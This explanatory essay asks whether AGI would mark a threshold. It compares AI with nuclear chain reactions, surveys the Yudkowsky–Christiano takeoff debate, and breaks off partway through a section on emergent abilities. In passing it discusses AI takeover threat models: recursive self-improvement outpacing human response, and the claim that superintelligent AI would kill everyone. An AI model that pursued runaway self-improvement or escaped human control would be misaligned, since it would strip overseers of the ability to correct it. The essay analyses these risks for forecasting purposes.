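# Does AGI have a threshold effect? Why matching humans on every digital task might, or might not, mark a discontinuity

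## What is meant by AGI, and what by a threshold effect?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do the whole range of intellectual work people do. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems, which do a single task such as playing chess or filtering spam. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology, and the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg spread it among computer scientists in the early 2000s. Several AI companies now name AGI as their goal.

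A threshold effect occurs when a small change in some underlying quantity produces a large change in behaviour once the quantity passes a certain value. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, dies away just below its critical point and grows just above it. People who study AI disagree about whether AGI would have such an effect. Some expect that AI able to do everything a person can do at a computer would set off a self-reinforcing acceleration in AI research and in industry. Others think "AGI" is a label for an arbitrary point in gradual progress, and that little will change when someone declares it has been reached. They disagree partly about what would happen, but also because they use "AGI" and "threshold" in several senses.

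### Economic, cognitive and graded definitions

The best-known economic definition comes from the charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018. AGI there means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The company's emphasis has since moved: heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, that dwell less on a future AGI and more on the present.)

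Defining AGI in terms of work is attractive because wages and prices already measure work, but it ties AGI to deployment. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that a system might be able to do a job and still earn nothing from it, for legal or social reasons. They would call such a system AGI based on what it can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite lesson in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. They therefore argue that OpenAI's phrase describes a state of the world, which nobody could test for by examining a system in a laboratory.

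Cognitive definitions leave out the market and describe AGI by the mental tasks it can do. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) define AGI as the ability to perform "all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans". The overview *AGI*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines it slightly more loosely as AI that takes over the great bulk of non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that run for months. The argument for a threshold needs a strict definition, so from here on, unless a named author uses the term differently, AGI means AI that matches skilled humans on every cognitive task a person can do at a computer, at a competitive cost.

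Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use a scale rather than a single cutoff, rating a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" AGI the 90th; "Exceptional" and "Superhuman" are the levels above that. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The September 2025 revision of the paper still listed no system at the Competent level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" for the Competent level in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They see no need to fix its boundary precisely, because they treat intelligence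 as a continuum.

### What turns on the wording

OpenAI and the DeepMind researchers refer to *most* tasks, while Trammell and Korinek refer to *all* tasks. The difference matters because the tasks a system cannot do may be the important ones. A system could handle 95 of every 100 kinds of office work and still be unable to decide which experiment to run next. It would satisfy "most", but a research laboratory would still need people. A definition that requires all tasks automatically includes research, which is why arguments for a threshold rely so heavily on the word "all".

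We can only guess how many years might separate AGI under one reading from AGI under the other, but Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has estimated a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which can also produce new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

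Some definitions also set a condition on cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, requires AGI to do human work "at a competitive cost". A related term, high-level machine intelligence, is stricter. In the wording given in *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, unaided machines must do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Without a cost condition, a single ruinously expensive demonstration would count as AGI. If a system matched a researcher but cost ten times as much to run, a laboratory that spent its whole payroll on AI would get a tenth of the labour.

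However, a cost gap can close quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold cost disadvantage disappears in about twenty months, but a workload that costs $1 billion today would still cost about $250,000 in six years. AI can therefore be able to do a task long before it is economical to use it.

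Most of these definitions also leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues exclude it deliberately because robots lag behind software. They think OpenAI's charter excludes it too, noting that the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Binder thinks the omission matters little, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, would rather include physical work in the milestone. She complains that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" lose people's attention and mean very different things to different readers. Her alternative is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

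Today's AI is jagged, meaning it exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Genewein and colleagues describe AI finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafting patches for them. But in August 2026, Binder compared Anthropic's model Claude, which was running a small shop, to a child with a lemonade stand.

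If AI abilities had risen evenly, the choice of definition would hardly matter, because a system would meet all of them at roughly the same time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, makes this point and concludes that the jaggedness, or unevenness, of AI abilities has ruined the term "AGI". In 2025 and early 2026, some serious people declared that AGI had been achieved, while others placed it a decade or more away. Toner advises anyone who predicts that AGI will bring a change of phase to name the specific milestone that would trigger it, such as fully automated AI research.

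### Four things a threshold could be

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, "AGI is a threshold" could be a claim about ability, a feedback loop, the world, or what observers can see. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The abilities of AI systems might show a discontinuity, which is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose a new training method takes AI in a single release from completing day-long projects to completing year-long ones. If the new model costs more to run than the staff it could replace, research and the economy will continue at their old speed. If its developer also keeps it in-house, outsiders won't notice the change.

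Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, and it might become self-sustaining. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1965 discussion of an "ultraintelligent machine". It explains that people, AI agents and automated tests can form the loop together, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A single program doesn't have to rewrite its own code, although the idea is commonly pictured that way.

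*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where the ratio of each gain in research ability to the previous one rises above 1. This happens when gains carry over from one development cycle to the next faster than the remaining problems get harder. Gains shrink if each is 0.9 times the size of the last, and grow if each is 1.1 times the size. The ratio depends on the whole research system, not on a particular level of intelligence, so it could pass 1 before AGI exists or stay below 1 afterwards. Self-improvement also doesn't require a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that each step would be only a little faster than the last, although the acceleration might look like a discontinuity to people living through it.

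The world might change suddenly even if AI systems' abilities don't. A price cut or a new law could lead thousands of firms to start using AI, within a year, for something it had been able to do for a long time. The reverse, a rapid gain in ability with little economic effect, has already happened on a small scale. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's costly benchmark of realistic job tasks from across the US economy, soon after the benchmark was released. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that economic effects nonetheless remained muted.

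Part of the gap between AI's test scores and its economic effects comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology into products, firms and institutions after its invention. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the path to those effects into four stages: better methods, products, early adoption and structural adaptation of the work itself. Progress can stall at any stage. The gap may also exist partly because benchmarks capture only part of what a job involves.

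Finally, observers might be able to tell that AGI had arrived, even if its arrival mattered very little. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* cites a press report that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft equated AGI with systems able to make $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check that figure, but nothing else would need to happen on the day it was reached. An important threshold might also be crossed without anyone noticing. Cotra, again in Planned Obsolescence, uses "adequacy" for the first moment at which AI systems could make some progress in AI research without humans, even with great difficulty. She argues that this moment would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to systems that could only just manage it.

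### The argument in steps

The central argument for a threshold concerns the feedback loop and the change in the world. It does not require a jump in ability, or that anyone recognise the moment the threshold is crossed. It starts from a distinction Benjamin Todd makes in *Do we already have AGI?* between a tool and a worker. AI with narrower abilities than a human makes people more productive, as other technologies do, whereas AI that can do almost everything a human can resembles an expansion of the labour pool.

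That new labour could do AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, among other jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides this work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. AI already does part of the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipelines of leading companies. The argument concerns the further point at which none of these tasks needs a person.

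1. *AGI does every cognitive task that a skilled person can do at a computer, at a competitive cost.* This is true by definition. The main objection is that jagged systems may never reach "every", or may reach it so gradually that no moment stands out.

2. *Those tasks include AI R&D, and the design and control of robots.* The main objection is that some of this work is not digital. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debate how much of it rests on tacit knowledge, which workers have and nobody has written down, and on hardware that today's robots lack.

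3. *The owners of AGI can therefore redirect AI labour to both.* Software copies perfectly, so an extra AI researcher requires more computing power and no years of education. The main objection is that labour may not be the scarce input. Research also needs compute for experiments and data from the real world, and more workers do not supply either.

4. *Progress in AI, and physical production, then stop depending on the number of humans.* Machines could improve machines and build more of them. The main objections are diminishing returns, if each new idea takes more effort to find than the last, and slow diffusion, if firms and laws change at a human pace.

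AI labour can go into production or research, and the results may differ. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production alone, with machines that build machines, would raise economic growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might accelerate growth or might leave it bounded. Binder's case for an industrial explosion accordingly assumes no new technology or recursive self-improvement, and rests on the fact that until now nobody could manufacture workers.

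Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out where Narayanan and Kapoor agree with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both sides define "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that before strong AGI, automating one part of AI research mostly shifts the bottleneck to another part, so total progress speeds up only moderately. They also agree that strong AGI, if developed and deployed within the next decade, would not be a normal technology, because such systems would move on to new tasks better than people do. The *AI 2027* group expects continuous progress that accelerates dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI can be built in a laboratory at all. They think building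 it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace.

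## What made the atomic bomb a threshold, and does AI share it?

The nuclear chain reaction is the standard example of a threshold effect, and people cite it both for and against the idea that AGI would have one. They often have different events in mind. In 1942 a pile of uranium in Chicago became able to sustain a chain reaction. In 1945 the United States exploded a weapon thousands of times more powerful, for its weight, than any earlier one. The threshold crossed in 1942 explains little of that weapon's power.

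### How a chain reaction sustains itself

When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the uranium, and surrounding materials absorb others. The rest split more nuclei, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. A reaction that starts with N neutrons has N × kⁿ neutrons after n generations.

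Suppose a reaction starts with a million neutrons, and each generation has k times as many as the last. After one generation, there are 990,000 neutrons if k is 0.99 and 1,010,000 if k is 1.01. After a thousand generations, there are about 43 in the first case and 21 billion in the second.

| Generations | k = 0.99 | k = 1.00 | k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 10 | 904,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,105,000 |
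| 100 | 366,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,705,000 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 1,000,000 | 21 billion |

The reaction is critical when k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, equals 1. Neutrons split nuclei the same way above and below that value. Repeated multiplication alone turns a 2% difference in k into a nearly 500-million-fold difference in the number of neutrons.

A pile below criticality still produces neutrons, because uranium atoms occasionally split by themselves. Each of these neutrons starts a chain that soon dies out. The average number of neutrons in a chain is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k), or 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. As a pile grows towards its critical size, its radiation therefore settles at higher and higher levels, and someone who knows the theory can use those levels to predict the critical size.

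### The Chicago pile, and why the speed of each generation matters

Enrico Fermi's team did this in 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They stacked layers of graphite and uranium and suppressed the reaction with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells the story. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, his team drew out the last rod a little at a time. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. In the middle of the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that the reaction would now become self-sustaining.

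It did, with a k of 1.0006. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. After those 14 doublings, an increase of about 16,000-fold, Fermi shut the pile down.

At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. The pile's power doubled in two minutes, so each generation lasted roughly a tenth of a second, which is very slow for a nuclear reaction. It was slow because some neutrons appear late. Fission releases more than 99% of its neutrons immediately, and these are called prompt neutrons. The remaining 0.65% or so are delayed neutrons, which emerge seconds or even minutes later as the fragments of the split nucleus decay. In a graphite pile, a generation of prompt neutrons takes only about a thousandth of a second. But the prompt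 neutrons in Fermi's pile could not keep the reaction going by themselves, because 1.0006 × 0.9935 is only 0.994. The reaction could grow only as the delayed neutrons appeared, which gave a person time to push in a rod.

Once k passes about 1.0065, a point called prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction without waiting for the delayed ones. At k = 1.01, a graphite pile would take about three seconds, not 28 minutes, to increase its radiation 16,000-fold. Bomb designers push k far above 1 in a dense core where each generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the explosion is over in about a millionth of a second, when the core has blown apart and k has dropped below 1 again.

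A reactor at rising power and an exploding bomb are thus both past the critical point. The value of k determines whether the reaction grows, and k and the generation time together determine whether anyone can control it.

### How abrupt was the bomb as a technology?

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the first nuclear weapons with earlier explosives. Chemical explosives had improved slowly since gunpowder, and in 1940 none was twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, even counting the weight of its casing. At the earlier rate of progress, that improvement would have taken about 7,000 years. That estimate is based on a constant percentage improvement each year, but other ways of drawing the trend also give more than 3,000 years.

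Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this jump had little to do with criticality, since older explosives also worked by chain reactions, though chemical ones. She attributes it to the greater energy that nuclear materials can release. Her *What's up with nuclear weapons?* lists the energy in a kilogram of various materials: 4.6 megajoules for TNT, 142 for compressed hydrogen (the richest chemical fuel on the list), about 580,000 for tritium (the poorest nuclear one) and about 80 million for uranium. Nothing falls between hydrogen and tritium. Per kilogram of bomb, Fat Man released less than a thousandth of the energy in a kilogram of uranium, but still thousands of times as much as TNT.

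Criticality might have contributed by ruling out weak early bombs. Too little fissile material produces no nuclear explosion at all, so Grace suggests that nobody could have started with a nuclear weapon slightly better than TNT and improved it from there. One of her readers objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with a yield of only ten tons of TNT. That weapon was also small, though, so it was still far more powerful than TNT for its weight. In any case, criticality isn't needed to explain most of the jump. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had improved perfectly smoothly over those years, each year would still have brought around a thousand years' worth of progress at the old rate.

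AI Impacts found no sign that the atomic bomb made explosive power suddenly cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 to manufacture for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed them, is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. These numbers are shaky. The TNT price covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb, and the manufacturing cost of an atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral just before take-off that his bomb had cost "about $25 million".

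Energy is also a poor measure of what bombs do to a city. Paul Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares atomic bombs with firebombing by cost per death. He takes the firebombing figure, £5,000 or perhaps $10,000, from a thesis. He assumes about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb, which is near the top of the usual estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On those figures, the atomic bombs produced during the war cost about as much per death as firebombing, even with development costs included. By 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred atomic bombs, they were about ten times cheaper.

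The atomic bomb did change how much a single aircraft could destroy. The firebombing of Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 killed on the order of 100,000 people, about as many as the Hiroshima bomb or more, but took some 300 bombers. One of Christiano's readers makes the same point about the war in general, noting that conventional bombing delivered more destructive power in total but over whole campaigns, while each atomic attack was a single mission.

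Even that advantage took years to become decisive, if it ever did. The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949. Christiano thinks this lead amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. Several of his readers disagree, because the bombs were few and heavy and the new jet fighters could intercept the slow planes that carried them. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly. The main bottleneck in making bombs was refining uranium and plutonium. One reader concludes that this makes the bomb a bad analogy for AI, since software is trivial to mass-produce once it is written. If that is right, AI could spread faster than the bomb did, although every running copy still needs computer chips.

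So the bomb was a discontinuity in energy per kilogram and in the power of a single aircraft, but apparently not in cost. Its largest jump came from the natural gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. She warns against recalling that AI is somehow like nuclear weapons, and that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, and concluding that AI will too.

### From uranium to minds

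Alan Turing compared minds with atomic piles, as early nuclear reactors were called, in the 1950 article that proposed the Turing test. He was answering an objection he attributed to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea and then goes quiet, just as the disturbance from a neutron dies out in a pile below critical size. Turing thought that most human minds are also subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, but that a small proportion are supercritical, so that a single idea may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument that it could.

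Turing was asking about originality, and his k is the number of ideas that each idea leads to. Yudkowsky uses the pile to describe an AI that improves itself, so his k is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. He concludes from the Chicago pile that a repetitive, regular process can still produce an abrupt change. With a k of 0.9994 the reaction dies out, while with a k of 1.0006 it keeps growing until something stops it. Adding one layer to the 56 already in the pile was enough to make it behave very differently.

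Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact. Neutrons are interchangeable, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and there is no common unit for counting improvements. He suggests that if improvements still set off more improvements regularly enough, one could estimate an average k at a coarse level.

Yudkowsky's readers noticed that he had not done so. Fermi used a precise model to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical. Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson, and one reader thought Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, because he at least had a model. Another replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. In that reader's view, the story of the pile shows that a sudden take-off is plausible, but not when it would happen. This seems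 right. The story refutes the claim that gradual changes can only have gradual effects, but we can't use it to work out what k is for AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of their book's supplement, and answer the title's question with "Probably." Some measures of AI progress rise smoothly, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but k also rises smoothly as uranium is added to a pile, and the effect is still abrupt. The table of neutron numbers above partly supports their argument, since a reaction that will die out and one that will explode both look like slow, steady trends for the first ten generations.

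Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know where the threshold for AI lies, and that ignorance is part of their case. Fermi could work safely near the critical point because he understood it in advance, and they think nobody understands AI nearly so well. Even nuclear physicists made mistakes. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test had three times the expected yield because its designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert. But their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a threshold, only on AI improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people. The possibility of a threshold matters to them because a threshold would leave less time to react.

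### The bomb as an "anti-analogy"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the Manhattan Project in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that building the bomb made sense as a milestone because its success was observable and its impact was immediate. A nuclear explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and the bomb contributed to a quick end to the war and then reshaped world politics. They expect that AGI will not be observable in this way or have an immediate impact.

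As evidence on observability, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the reactions to o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen regarded it as AGI, the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, and others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think these observers had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies greatly with the kind of work. On impact, they argue that firms and institutions take decades to absorb a new technology.

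They also think the nuclear comparison misleads people about secrecy. A government could hope to keep a weapon's design within its own laboratories, but hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and their knowledge spreads quickly. Many analysts were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly caught up with American developers in early 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that those analysts had been picturing AI as something like the bomb.

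The bomb had an immediate impact partly because the US military had prepared to use it. The United States bombed Hiroshima only three weeks after the first test, but its Army Air Forces had been training a special bomber unit since December 1944, so the slow work of putting the technology to use took place before the technology existed. Companies could prepare for AGI in a similar way, though it is hard to imagine a whole economy preparing as thoroughly as one bomber unit.

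Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement may be possible, that it could speed up AI research without limit, and that it might have some sudden effects on the world even if most adoption stays slow. They want early-warning systems for it. But they deny that this makes AGI a milestone, because AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other.

### What would correspond to k and to the generation time?

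Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the pile, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with the explosion. Both comparisons can be sound, because the pile had neither the visible explosion nor the immediate effect that Narayanan and Kapoor look for. When it went critical it gave off half a watt of heat, according to the Nuclear Museum, which is less than a small torch bulb uses. The scientists in the room needed instruments to detect the change. One of them, Arthur Compton, reported it in code to James Conant, a senior official in wartime research, according to the American Physical Society. Nobody else noticed anything for two and a half years. An AI company could likewise cross a threshold in its own research with no visible sign and no immediate effect on the economy.

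For AI, the ratio of successive gains in research ability would correspond to k, though the comparison needs care. In a bomb, k stays nearly constant for many generations because each neutron leaves the rest of the uranium almost unchanged. Each discovery in AI, however, changes what remains to be discovered, so k might start above 1 and fall below it as the easy improvements run out, much as a bomb's k does when the core flies apart. If so, how far AI got before k fell below 1 would matter more than whether k was ever above 1.

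The other difficulty is measurement. Fermi could tell a k of 0.9994 from one of 1.0006. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that feedback loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near such borderlines, while our measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy. If k for AI were close to 1, we probably couldn't tell whether it was above or below 1.

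Ord also borrows the term "generation time" from nuclear physics and other fields, for the time AI takes to go around the loop once. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-printing machines can take decades. The quickest loops probably run out of improvements soon, because they leave the model itself unchanged.

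To see how much the generation time matters, suppose k is 1.1. The gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. If a round takes six months, doubling takes more than three and a half years, which leaves time to notice and respond. If a round takes a week, doubling takes less than two months.

Human researchers may slow the loop as delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction. As long as one step in each round needs a person, the round can't finish until that person does, however fast the other steps are. Automating the last such step might greatly shorten the generation time while hardly changing k, as happens when a pile reaches prompt criticality. This would be a reason to draw the line at AI that can do every research task rather than most of them, but only if people are the bottleneck. Experiments and training runs take time no matter who orders them, so Ord expects the generation time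 to stop falling at some point. He adds that the pace could still be dangerous without runaway growth, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into every year.

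## Does general ability itself arrive in a jump?

AI could pass a threshold through a self-sustaining feedback loop, but its ability might also jump without one. People who expect such a jump often cite human evolution, in which general intelligence seems to have arrived suddenly.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a jump in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring, but the two have the same main parts. Humans have no extra organ for engineering that would explain why they have been to the moon and chimpanzees have not. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet within a few million years an enormous gap in ability had opened up. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that small improvements to an AI could have similarly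 large results.

In written debates with other researchers in 2021, Yudkowsky stressed how broad human ability is. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else. Natural selection favored people who were good at chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, not people who knew any of these subjects, yet the brains that evolved this way turned out to be good enough for all of them. Because natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky thinks some small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must bring in a great many skills at once, and that AI developers might come across its equivalent.

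Size alone is probably not that addition. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That increase equals five or six enlargements in a row, each proportionally as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to ours. The models improved greatly, but no single enlargement produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Parameters aren't brain tissue, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the crucial change might be a design nobody has thought of yet.

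In an influential reply, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that evolution put little pressure on chimpanzees to design tools or pass on knowledge, because their survival depended very little on either. Simple changes that would have made them much better at both could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once those skills began to matter for survival, they improved quickly. Natural selection also does not favor traits for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching others even when their group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful from the start. They will adopt any simple change that makes a system much more useful as soon as they find it, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

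Christiano also relies on the general pattern that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology first. AI a little short of AGI would then already have changed the world a great deal by the time AGI arrived. This takeoff is "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's. Christiano guessed in 2021 that once AI's output in a field matched humans' output, its impact would double in about a year, rather than in weeks.

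Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner may have most of a later system's parts but hardly any of its effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, but they have nowhere near a tenth of our impact on the planet. Likewise, nobody launched a cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions. He said that what evolution selected for may explain when the jump happened, but that a small change with wide effects exists regardless.

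Yudkowsky seems right that such a change exists. It is less clear that AI developers will meet it as abruptly. Christiano expects them to reach general ability early, while their systems are still weak in other respects, so that its arrival makes little difference at first. Yudkowsky found this plausible but doubted the weakness would last, because developers could quickly give a promising system a hundred times as much compute.

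### Brains or culture?

Much of the difference between an engineer and a chimpanzee comes from teaching. Nobody could design a reactor without knowledge that thousands of other people discovered and wrote down. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on Christiano's reply, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland which suggest that the value of culture rises steeply as copying becomes more accurate.

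Suppose each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly. On average, the skill then reaches ten people, counting its inventor, before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it reaches twenty people, and at 99% a hundred. The formula is the same as for a dying chain of neutrons, with copying accuracy in place of k. A modest improvement in memory or imitation could therefore turn a species that keeps losing its inventions into one that builds on them. If this happened to our ancestors, the threshold they crossed was in passing on knowledge.

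Language models start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge because they learn from a large part of what people have written. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo said in 2021 that he had found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He concluded that humans' rise was partly due to a sharp cultural shift that AI will not repeat. He added that the rise would have been more gradual if early humans had been able to learn from another intelligent species, as AI can. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages our ancestors lacked, since developers can add more chips but nobody can make a human brain a hundred times larger or merge it with others.

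Christiano's reply depends on AI developers being better than evolution at noticing simple improvements. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* doubts that they are. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of nearly all modern AI, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. The essay also questions whether anyone who had never seen an animal with a culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees would gain from one. It gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. Christiano's reply requires both to be true, which has a 15% chance if they are independent. The essay's numbers are guesses, though, and it still calls his argument plausible.

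The size of a jump may also depend on how late an overlooked idea is discovered. Compute keeps getting cheaper. If good ideas mainly save compute, growth in compute will smooth out their uneven arrival. But if they mainly let developers use more compute, an idea that would have brought a small gain ten years ago might bring a very large one today. The essay tentatively favors the second possibility.

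### How often do technologies jump?

Evolution produced only one species like ours, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. The history of technology offers more cases. In 2020 AI Impacts finished a study of 37 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. Its researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They included the atomic bomb, the gigantic steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

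About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large discontinuities. That probably overstates how common they are, because the researchers picked many of the trends after someone suggested they contained a jump.

One reader of the 2021 debates made a rougher survey of fifty technologies and judged that twelve of them, or 24%, had plausibly had a big discontinuity. Other readers disputed several of his cases. He had included the MOSFET, the kind of transistor in nearly all modern chips, but the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and the computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate after their invention as before. One reader objected more generally that 24% is the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's whole history, and that the chance of one just as AI becomes AGI should be much lower unless that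 point is special.

Christiano argued that jumps should become less common as AI matures, because sudden progress is easier on problems that few people have worked on. Programs that play the board game Go improved sharply in the mid-2010s, when a large team at DeepMind took up a problem that had previously attracted much smaller efforts. By the time anyone is close to AGI, Christiano argued, the industry will have spent so much on research that few big, easy improvements will be left.

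Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought that this counting missed the point. He argued that general intelligence has already transformed the world once, so its effects depend on how minds work, and we can learn very little about that from the histories of steam engines and telescopes. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he would agree if general intelligence worked on entirely new principles, as the atomic bomb did, but that he saw no reason to think the brain is a different kind of thing from a neural network. Much of the disagreement is about whether AGI needs something that today's AI lacks altogether. If it is only today's AI with more of everything, the trends so far are a reasonable guide to how it will arrive, but otherwise they may not be.

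### Jumps that came from the scoring

Researchers once thought they had found many jumps in the abilities of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, including simple arithmetic, on which small models did little better than chance but performance rose sharply above a certain size. Researchers could not have predicted the improvement from the smaller models' scores.

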